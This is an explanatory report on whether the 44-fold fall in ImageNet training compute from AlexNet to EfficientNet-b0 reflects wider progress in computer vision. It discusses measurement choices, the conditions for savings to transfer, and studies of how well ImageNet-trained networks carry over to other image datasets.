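# How representative ImageNet-from-scratch efficiency is of progress in computer vision

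## How training efficiency on ImageNet is measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are, and which pixels belong to them. One of its basic tasks is image classification, in which a system picks the right label for a picture from a fixed list. ImageNet has been the best-known test of this task for more than a decade, and researchers have mostly reported results on it as accuracy, the share of pictures labeled correctly. Progress can also be measured by how much computation it takes to train a network to a fixed accuracy. That amount fell steeply after 2012, and the drop has become a well-known measure of algorithmic progress in AI. However, it reflects only one task and one dataset, which are a small part of computer vision.

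### ImageNet and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs organised by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its builders collected images from search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each one showed. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories. In 2012 they fixed that subset at 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking results, and 100,000 test images whose labels they did not release. A model's score "on ImageNet" nearly always refers to this subset.

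Each picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a system that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. This score is called top-5 accuracy, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the competition entries ranked in the same order on both scores.

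The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The turning point came in 2012, when a network now known as AlexNet won with an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

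### Training from scratch, and what it costs

A neural network starts with random parameters and gives random answers. During training it processes a picture (the forward pass), an algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and the parameters move slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One run through the training set is an epoch, and networks usually need many. Training from scratch means starting from random parameters and learning only from the benchmark's training images. The alternative is to start from a network already trained on other data.

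Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), in the training run that produces the finished model. It excludes failed attempts and earlier tuning. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's study of the growth in compute use, estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image in the forward pass, then by 2 because a multiply-add is two operations, and by 3 because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This gives roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The second multiplies a third of the two processors' peak speed, their assumed actual speed, by the training time, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. The two estimates agree well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for.

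According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some counting tools treat a multiply-add as one operation and others as two, so published operation counts for the same network can differ twofold. Comparisons between networks are still valid if both are counted the same way.

### The 44-fold fall

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) borrows its approach from classical computer science. Every correct sorting algorithm returns the same sorted list, so algorithms can be compared by how many steps they take. Neural networks have no such common end point, so Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as one. They chose AlexNet because it had set off the wave of interest in neural networks, which gave them the longest run of later models to compare.

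They trained an AlexNet themselves from public code, and its top-5 accuracy of 79.1% became the target. The original paper implies 83.0%, but Krizhevsky and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each test picture, while Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop throughout. For the later networks they relied mostly on existing re-implementations, chiefly the example models of the software library PyTorch, with the library's suggested settings and little tuning. They then noted the epoch in which each network first matched AlexNet, and computed

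*training compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to reach 79.1%*

Every network trains on the same 1.28 million images, so a newer one can train more efficiently than AlexNet only by using fewer operations per image or making fewer passes through the data.

The table lists the networks that successively held the record. The epochs and operations come from Hernandez and Brown, and the dates come from *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public tracker of state-of-the-art (SOTA) results that OpenAI set up alongside the paper. A teraflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a trillion operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

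| Network | Published | Epochs to 79.1% | Billion FLOPs per image | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
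| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

The per-image column covers the forward pass and counts a multiply-add once; the compute column includes the threefold allowance for both passes.

EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold efficiency gain over AlexNet is the product of two reductions, calculated before rounding. It needed 4 epochs where AlexNet needed 90, a reduction of about 22 times, and 0.39 billion operations per image where AlexNet needed 0.77 billion, a reduction of 2.0 times. Earlier record holders got their gains in different proportions. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet, so its gain came entirely from needing fewer epochs, whereas the ShuffleNets' gains came more from using fewer operations per image.

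The 44-fold fall in training compute from 2012 to 2019 is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

### How firm the number is

The 44-fold figure is less exact than it looks, and Hernandez and Brown acknowledged several of the reasons. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and its last 28 epochs added almost nothing. If its developers had stopped training at 62 epochs, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The result therefore depends on how long the baseline's developers happened to train it, in this case by a factor of about one and a half.

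The results for later networks also depend on the training recipe. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and recipes usually lower it during training. With a schedule that cut the rate tenfold after 30 epochs, many networks reached the target accuracy at exactly epoch 31, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drop with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency gain by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The change seems fair, since the measured compute should not depend on when a drop is scheduled. Still, a modest change in recipe can shift the result by as much as several years of research would at the measured rate.

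EfficientNet-b0's row is harder to compare with the others. Its four epochs come from correspondence with its creators, who ran it with a shortened warm-up phase. *EfficientNet* (2019) also describes an automated search for the network's design, which scored each candidate by its accuracy multiplied by (FLOPs/T)^−0.07, where T is a target of 400 million operations per image. A design with twice the target's operations loses about 5% of its score. The search therefore explicitly favored low compute per image, but the 0.069 teraflop/s-days excludes the compute used by the search itself. OpenAI estimated that an earlier, unrelated search, which trained 12,800 candidate networks, took at least 22 petaflop/s-days, about 4,000 times its figure for AlexNet. Leaving EfficientNet out and stopping at ShuffleNet v2 gives a 25-fold gain by mid-2018.

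Other omissions make the measured gain too small. Only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet-level accuracy. Designers generally tune a network for its accuracy at the end of training, not for how soon it passes an early milestone, so tuning the newer networks for this target could only have raised their gains. Hernandez and Brown's tests suggested that the record holders, ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, were already close to the right size for the target, but ResNet-50, the standard network of the 2015 generation, became 2.1 times as efficient when they shrank it. They also left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the hardware. The largest omission is AlexNet itself, because the method measures gains only after a network has reached the target and gives no credit for the advance that made the target reachable. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission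 probably outweighed everything they had measured.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the target accuracy, strongly at the frontier and fairly mildly below it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving time of nine months. They point out that an easy target makes old algorithms look better, because a little extra compute is enough for them to reach it, while at a very hard target almost all the credit goes to new ones. Their estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% to 5.4 months for 84%, and then to 0.7 months for 88%, which is higher than any network in their comparison had reached without additional training data.

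### Why only ImageNet data counts

OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records to its tracker. For the vision benchmark, a network could learn only from ImageNet, without human captions, other images or any other data. OpenAI did allow automated augmentation, meaning computer-made variations of the pictures such as crops and mirror images.

The measure excludes outside data so that it can isolate progress in algorithms. Better results in AI come from better algorithms, more or better data, and more compute. When the accuracy target and the data are both fixed, a difference in compute between two networks has to come from the algorithms, which here include the network's design and its training recipe. If outside data were allowed, a team could start from a network already trained on a hundred million other photographs, fine-tune it on ImageNet for a fraction of an epoch, and report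 only the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning. Even if the team counted the earlier training, it would be unclear how much of the saving came from the method and how much from the extra photographs.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem. They had fixed the categories and images so that entries would be comparable, and when they let teams use outside data in 2014, they put those entries in separate tracks. Under the rule, the tracker cannot include a method whose whole advantage comes from learning from other data.

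OpenAI created the tracker's repository in April 2020 and, according to a record from January 2025, last changed it on 1 June 2020. The tracker's final vision entry at AlexNet's level is still EfficientNet-b0, so the 44-fold figure covers only 2012 to 2019.

### What the authors claimed beyond ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown called it "unclear" how far the trend would generalise to other tasks, and the first limitation they listed was the small number of data points. But they did provide some further measurements.

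"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also reports progress toward a higher ImageNet target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached it about four years later with 10 times less compute, a halving every 17 months. The paper takes the similarity to the 16-month halving time for AlexNet-level accuracy as a sign that the rate does not depend much on the target, though it describes this check as shallow. The factor of 10 is also uncertain. The tracker repeats it but lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of about 23. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and if the true factor is 23, the halving time is under a year.

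Outside vision, the main example in "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" is English-to-French translation. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, matched the quality of Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute, so the compute required halved about every six months. The paper calculates this factor by dividing Seq2Seq's estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by a fifth of the Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, because the Transformer matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. This comparison is looser than the ImageNet one because the tracker did not restrict training data for translation. The paper also reports efficiency gains of 8-fold in the board game Go and 5-fold in the video game Dota 2, each over a year or less, but cautions that each came largely from a single research group and belonged to a different regime.

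On this evidence, they suspected that similar rates of improvement would appear on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed there had been large progress. Their reason was that the techniques they credited for most of the 44-fold gain are not specific to photographs: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training; residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer; sparser connections between units; and better ways of scaling and searching for designs. They based this attribution mostly on other papers' claims, not on experiments that removed one technique at a time. They also conceded that heavily funded problems may be disproportionately the ones where progress comes easily, and that the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. They still used the ImageNet trend to estimate that the effective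 compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold by 2018, a step they labelled as more speculative than the rest.

### Three conclusions that need separate evidence

Readers may take the 44-fold figure to support any of three claims about computer vision, and these claims are easy to confuse.

The mildest claim is that models that do better on ImageNet also do better on other vision tasks. For example, replacing AlexNet with a more accurate network in a system that detects pedestrians in street scenes should help it find more of them. This claim is about quality and could be true even if training the detector took as much compute as before, so figures for training compute can't confirm or refute it.

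A stronger claim is that the same saving appears on other tasks, so that the compute needed to reach a given score at detecting pedestrians, for example, also fell about 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown's additional measurements are only indirectly relevant to this claim, because the ResNet-50 comparison also uses ImageNet and translation is not a vision task. They did not measure a second vision task.

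Forecasters need the halving every 16 months to continue. It might not, even if the saving occurred throughout the field until 2019, because researchers may since have used up the easy improvements or turned to problems where ImageNet's fixed data no longer matters. Hernandez and Brown left this question to others, writing that making credible forecasts of such trends was a substantial enterprise of its own.

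## When a saving on ImageNet would carry over to another task

A saving on ImageNet carries over to another task only if developers reuse something from the ImageNet work there. They can reuse the architecture (the network's layout of layers and connections), the weights (the parameter values that training produced), or the training recipe, which covers the learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and regularisation (measures that keep a network from memorising its training data). Developers can reuse any one of these without the other two.

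### Architecture, weights and recipe

Sometimes ImageNet weights add very little accuracy. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained the Inception v4 network on about 8,000 photographs of 196 kinds of car. It reached 92.7% accuracy starting from random weights and 93.3% starting from ImageNet weights, so a developer who took only the architecture would have lost 0.6 percentage points.

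A training recipe can also carry over to another task without the network, but its benefit varies. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, fixes the networks, datasets and hardware and measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a set score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of its first competition. The winning entry used Distributed Shampoo, a rule for turning training errors into parameter changes. It reached the target 2.1 times as fast as the baseline on ImageNet with a vision transformer (a network that handles a picture as a sequence of patches), 1.5 times as fast on reconstructing MRI scans, and 1.1 times as fast on translation. With ResNet-50, also on ImageNet, neither the winner nor the baseline reached the target reliably within the time allowed.

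Recipes usually need retuning as well. For the 2026 round, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings of each of four training algorithms on nine tasks. Each algorithm's best single setting for all nine tasks kept between 41.5% and 65.5% of the speed score it got with the best setting for each task. The round's overall winner reached six of the nine targets but missed both ImageNet targets.

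### The condition for an equal saving

Suppose that accuracy on some target task depends only on ImageNet accuracy, and always rises when ImageNet accuracy rises. Write *a* for a network's ImageNet accuracy and *g(a)* for its accuracy on the target task. If *g* is strictly increasing, then for any ImageNet threshold *a\**

*a ≥ a\** exactly when *g(a) ≥ g(a\*)*

Exactly the same networks therefore pass the ImageNet threshold and the matching target threshold. At every date from 2012 to 2019, the network that needs the least ImageNet training compute to pass is the same for both. The saving in ImageNet training compute must then also be the same on both tasks, 44-fold for AlexNet-level accuracy.

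The argument depends only on how the networks rank in accuracy, so the curve need not be straight. A point of accuracy on ImageNet might correspond to three points on the target or to a tenth of a point.

The relevant saving depends on the threshold the target task requires. If a user needs a score that corresponds to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, the relevant figure is the saving Hernandez and Brown found at that level, not the 44-fold saving. The curve must also hold for partly trained networks, including EfficientNet-b0 after four epochs, when it is far from its final accuracy.

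### Scatter around the curve

Real networks do not sit on one curve. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) trained 500 architectures from scratch on ImageNet and eight other classification datasets. It compared the order of the networks on different datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The condition above requires a correlation of exactly 1. The order on pictures of insects was close to the ImageNet order, but the correlation was negative for spotting power lines and for sorting natural scenes. All 500 networks used about the same amount of computation per image, so differences in size cannot explain the disagreement.

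Scatter changes the saving because the saving depends on a single network, the cheapest one that passes:

*saving = AlexNet's training compute ÷ training compute of the cheapest network that passes the target threshold*

EfficientNet-b0 has the largest saving on ImageNet, a factor of 44, followed by ShuffleNet v2 with 25. If EfficientNet-b0 misses the threshold on the target task and ShuffleNet v2 meets it, the saving measured there is 25. Over the same seven years, a saving of 25 instead of 44 makes the halving time nearly a fifth longer.

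EfficientNet-b0 could lose the record without failing outright. The count stops as soon as a network matches AlexNet, so a record holder has almost no margin. If EfficientNet-b0 needed eight epochs of ImageNet training instead of four to reach the target, its factor would drop to 22 and ShuffleNet v2 would take the record with 25.

Scatter can also make the saving larger. A network that uses very little compute and just misses AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet might match it on the target task, and if AlexNet does badly there, later networks have a lower accuracy to match. On average, though, scatter probably makes the saving smaller. The record holders were chosen for their ImageNet results, and EfficientNet's designers searched for a layout that scored well on ImageNet, so some of their advantage is likely to be specific to that dataset.

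### A flat curve

On some tasks, a network with higher ImageNet accuracy performs no better. One of the datasets Tuggener and colleagues used has 40,000 pictures of concrete, half of them showing cracks. Nearly every architecture had an error between 0 and 0.5%, and a network's ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to its error on this dataset.

On a task like finding cracks in concrete, no accuracy threshold corresponds to AlexNet's level on ImageNet, because networks well below that level would also do well enough. AlexNet's 90 epochs are therefore the wrong baseline, since a developer in 2012 could have done the task with much less compute. The true saving since then could be almost anything, and it can't be estimated from ImageNet results. For such tasks, Tuggener and colleagues advise choosing a network by how much compute it needs and how complex it is.

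A curve can also level off below a useful score, for example when the target dataset is small or its labels contain mistakes. Then no ImageNet network passes the threshold, however much compute is used, so there is no saving to measure.

### Costs outside the ImageNet run

Even a perfect curve guarantees a saving only in ImageNet training compute, and the target task needs compute of its own. An object detector, for example, usually processes much larger images than an ImageNet classifier and has extra parts to train.

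When developers reuse a pretrained model, the cost divides simply. Let *P* be the compute for pretraining, *N* the number of tasks that share the pretrained model, and *F* the compute for fine-tuning on one task. All *N* tasks together cost *P + N × F*, so

*cost per task = P/N + F*

Kornblith and colleagues' fine-tuning runs give a realistic *F*. Each run took 20,000 steps of 256 pictures, which is 5.12 million pictures, or four passes through ImageNet. The table below applies this *F* to three networks from Hernandez and Brown's comparison, assuming that pretraining stops at AlexNet-level accuracy and that all three then reach the target score after the same fine-tuning run. The unit of compute is one epoch of AlexNet training.

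| Tasks sharing the model (N) | AlexNet, cost per task | EfficientNet-b0, cost per task | ShuffleNet v2, cost per task | Saving with EfficientNet-b0 | Saving with ShuffleNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 23 | 22 |
| 10 | 13 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Very many | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

With a single task, fine-tuning already cuts EfficientNet-b0's saving from 44-fold to 23-fold. As *N* grows, *P/N* shrinks towards zero and *F* makes up nearly all of the compute, so reducing *P* matters less. Needing fewer epochs lowers only *P*, while using fewer operations per image also lowers *F*, because fine-tuning processes images too. Most of EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain comes from needing fewer epochs, and with many tasks only the 2.0-fold gain from fewer operations per image remains. ShuffleNet v2, which uses 5.5 times fewer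 operations per image than AlexNet, ranks second on ImageNet but needs half as much compute as EfficientNet-b0 with ten tasks.

For a developer who downloads a pretrained model that thousands of others also use, *N* is very large and the total is practically *F*. If the developer instead freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, *F* is tiny, and *P/N* remains the larger share until many more tasks use the model. In either case, a better pretrained model might need less fine-tuning, a saving that the ImageNet measure leaves out.

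### Correlated accuracy and measured savings

Most of the evidence on transfer compares accuracies. Kornblith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on 12 other datasets after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that models that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on other datasets, but much weaker evidence that a compute saving on ImageNet would be the same on those datasets.

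The main reason is that such a correlation doesn't account for training time or compute. Larger networks tend to be more accurate on many datasets, so accuracies could correlate closely even if nobody had ever made training more efficient. Conversely, an algorithm that halves training time without changing the final accuracy is a large saving, but a comparison of final accuracies would not show it.

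A correlation also describes a whole group of networks, whereas the saving depends on the one network that reaches the required accuracy with the least compute. At a correlation of 0.96, the part of the target-task accuracies that ImageNet accuracy does not explain still has a spread about 28% as large as the total, which is enough to make a network near the threshold fail. The 16 networks in the comparison had top-1 accuracies of 71.6% to 80.8%, all well above AlexNet's, so their results cannot show whether the ranking of networks holds at AlexNet's accuracy, where the 44-fold saving occurs.

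The compute needed to improve accuracy also differs between tasks. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated how training compute rises with performance, using the hardware and training time that papers reported. Their fits imply that cutting the error by a tenth takes about 4 times as much compute on ImageNet and roughly 190 times as much in object detection. The detection figure is unreliable because it comes from small improvements over a narrow range. But if the difference is anywhere near that large, an algorithm could save very different amounts of compute on two tasks, even if both rank networks in the same order.

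### What researchers have measured directly

A direct test would be to fix a score on the target task, train each year's networks until they reach it, and count every operation. No published study appears to have done this over several years for object detection, segmentation or any vision task other than classification. Thompson and colleagues included detection, but they related computing power to accuracy and did not track the computation needed to reach a fixed score over time. Their analysis of benchmarks other than ImageNet was more limited because few papers reported enough detail to work out the computation per network pass.

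The closest dataset to ImageNet in vision is CIFAR-10, another classification dataset, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) cut the time to reach 94% accuracy to 3.29 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor. The last winner of DAWNBench, a training-speed competition that ended in 2020, needed the equivalent of about 32 seconds, roughly ten times as long. But that winner spread the work over eight processors, and the single-processor method it was based on took only about 10 seconds, so the gain over that method is about threefold. Jordan also notes that the best CIFAR-10 method of 2011 used 26 times as many operations to reach 80.5% as the new one takes to reach 94%. Since the new method passes 80.5% on its way to 94%, the compute needed to reach 80.5% has fallen at least 26-fold in 13 years. This is only a lower bound,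 so we can't tell from it whether CIFAR-10 kept pace with ImageNet.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of language models' efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If vision works the same way, a saving measured on a small ImageNet run may not carry over to a task that takes far more compute.

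The ImageNet figure still has to stand in for all of computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares rates of progress in different areas of AI, and for computer vision it uses the nine-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from ImageNet in 2022.

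## Transfer to other image classification datasets

Other classification datasets are an easy test of whether ImageNet progress carries over, because only the images and labels change. Networks that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on other sets of web photographs. This link is much weaker for images taken for a specific purpose, such as retinal scans or chest X-rays, and it sometimes disappears among networks designed after about 2014.

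### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues tested their 16 convolutional networks in three settings. They fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained networks on each new dataset, trained the networks on it from scratch, and trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the final features of a network with frozen ImageNet weights. The 12 datasets covered flowers, food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures, scenes and everyday objects, and ranged in size from 2,040 training images (flowers) to 75,750 (food).

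A one-point gain means more at high accuracy than at 50%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. Kornblith and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), before averaging over datasets and computing correlations.

On that scale, the correlation was 0.99 for linear probes, 0.96 for fine-tuning and 0.55 for training from scratch. The from-scratch correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, which was not statistically significant. On these smaller datasets, the lack of data probably limits accuracy more than the network design does.

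Training from scratch is the setting closest to the 44-fold measure, since only the architecture and the training method carry over. In this setting, ImageNet accuracy was also the weakest predictor of accuracy on other datasets. But developers rarely train from scratch on small datasets, and for good reason. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

Fine-tuning also took far fewer steps than training from scratch. Kornblith and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. Fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average and training from scratch took 19,531, about 17 times as many. These counts exclude pretraining. They tested only one network, Inception v4, so the comparison can't show whether newer networks need less fine-tuning than older ones.

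### Training choices that help only on ImageNet

The 0.99 correlation depends on which trained networks are compared. When Kornblith and colleagues first ran linear probes on networks that other researchers had trained and published, the correlation was only 0.37 and not significant (p = 0.16). Two network families, ResNets and DenseNets, repeatedly outperformed networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

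They traced the problem to four choices in the recipe for the Inception networks, which several later networks had copied:

- label smoothing, which softens the training labels so that the network does not aim for complete certainty
- dropout, which switches off random features during training
- an auxiliary classifier, an extra output attached partway through the network
- leaving out one adjustable parameter, the scale, in batch normalisation

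These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on linear probes was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. Kornblith and colleagues retrained every network without them. The 0.99 comes from these retrained networks, so it applies to architectures trained with one shared recipe. A developer who picks among published models by their ImageNet scores should expect a value closer to 0.37, at least with frozen features. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

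The follow-up *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-50 with nine objectives (the formulas that score a network's errors during training). The standard objective reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and the two best alternatives reached 77.9%. But with linear probes on the car dataset, the standard objective reached 60.3%, while those two alternatives reached 56.1% and 36.7%. After fine-tuning, the best alternative beat the standard objective by an average of 0.2 points across eight datasets, which was not a significant difference.

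The alternative objectives pack images of the same ImageNet class closer together and push different classes further apart, which helps on ImageNet but discards differences within a class. ImageNet has only ten broad classes of car, while the car dataset has 196 classes, each a combination of make, model and year, so the new task needs the discarded detail. On the pet dataset, where most breeds are ImageNet classes, several alternatives did slightly better than the standard objective. The damage was confined to the last layers of the network, so fine-tuning could repair it.

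### Cheap training recipes

If small changes in recipe can raise ImageNet accuracy and lower transfer, a recipe that saves compute on ImageNet may also reduce accuracy on other datasets. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) provides a good test, with three new recipes for an unchanged ResNet-50. A3, which uses the least compute, trains for 100 epochs on 160 × 160 pixel images, while the default recipe in the PyTorch library trains for 90 epochs at 224 × 224. Judging by pixel count, A3 needs a little under 60% of the default's operations, yet it scores two points higher on ImageNet. A1, which uses the most compute, trains for 600 epochs. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and after fine-tuning on five other datasets.

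| Dataset | PyTorch default | A3 (cheap) | A1 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| iNaturalist 2019 (species) | 73.2 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Flowers | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 98.3 |

A3 fell behind the default on three of the five datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it made a third more errors. Wightman and colleagues suspect that its lower training resolution is the cause. A developer who wants to match the default recipe's score gets the full pretraining saving on cars and species, but none on CIFAR-100, where A3 scores lower. A1 gained 4.3 points on ImageNet but at most 0.7 on any of the other datasets.

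The training recipe can also change which network scores higher on ImageNet itself. With its original recipe, EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.1%, one point above ResNet-50 with the default recipe. With A3, it scored 73.0%, five points below ResNet-50 trained the same way.

The four-epoch run behind the 44-fold figure cuts training far more than the A3 recipe does. Kornblith and colleagues tested linear probes on Inception v4 every 12 epochs during training. Without the regularisation that harms transfer, features were best for most datasets at about the point where ImageNet accuracy peaked, so stopping early usually makes them less useful. With heavy regularisation, earlier checkpoints often transferred better than the final one. These results don't settle whether EfficientNet-b0's features after four epochs are as useful as AlexNet's.

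### Pictures that did not come from the web

All 12 datasets in the 2018 comparison consist of pictures from the web, many found by keyword search on sites such as Flickr. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets of pictures taken for scientific, medical or commercial purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset and tuned the training settings extensively for each network. The networks ranged from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to ConvNeXt, a 2022 design, and the best reached 83.4%.

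Across the full range of ImageNet accuracy, networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally did better on the target tasks. When Fang and colleagues kept only the networks above 70% on ImageNet, most of the trend disappeared. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the target task (scored from 0 to 100) for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Correlation above 70% | Slope above 70% |
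|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin cancer | 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Crop diseases | 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Eye damage from diabetes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

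Ten extra points on ImageNet thus bring roughly three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets. The gain was far larger on the protein images than on the cassava leaves, even though the leaves are ordinary colour photographs and the protein images look nothing like ImageNet.

The slope also depends on the metric. The melanoma competition used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. When Fang and colleagues used accuracy instead, the networks' ranking was closer to their ImageNet ranking.

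### Whether the networks had hit a ceiling

A flat line may only mean that the task is too easy to separate the networks, as with the cracks in concrete. If so, other methods should not do much better. Four of the six datasets came from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a shared dataset, so Fang and colleagues could compare their networks with those teams' results.

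The score for the retinal images is the quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with doctors' severity grades from 0 to 4 and penalises larger disagreements more heavily. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the winning entry scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues found that stronger augmentation of colour and geometry alone raised the score by about 0.03. Going by the fitted slope, ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy would raise it by about 0.001.

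They then used larger input images and more training data. ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890. The winning team got 0.927 from a single Inception-ResNet v2 with further changes to its training. There was plenty of room for improvement on this task, but newer ImageNet architectures did not improve the results.

The evidence from the other datasets is less clear. On cassava leaves, the winning team's EfficientNet-B4, MobileNet and vision transformer scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%, and combining them gave 91.3%, so there was some room for improvement. Accuracy on EuroSAT was near its ceiling. Every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on EuroSAT, and most scored over 99%, so EuroSAT's slope of zero is weak evidence against transfer.

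### Why the two comparisons disagree

These results can't be fully explained by early progress on ImageNet being general and later progress being specific to ImageNet. All 16 networks in the 2018 comparison scored above 71% on ImageNet, the range where Fang and colleagues found that transfer accuracy mostly did not rise with ImageNet accuracy. Yet the ImageNet accuracy of those 16 networks still predicted transfer to web photographs very well.

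Differences in method don't explain it either. Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own set-up and again found a strong correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a small number of classes is probably not the cause, at least for fine-tuned networks. The two studies used training sets of similar size, and a network's parameter count predicted accuracy on the new datasets no better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

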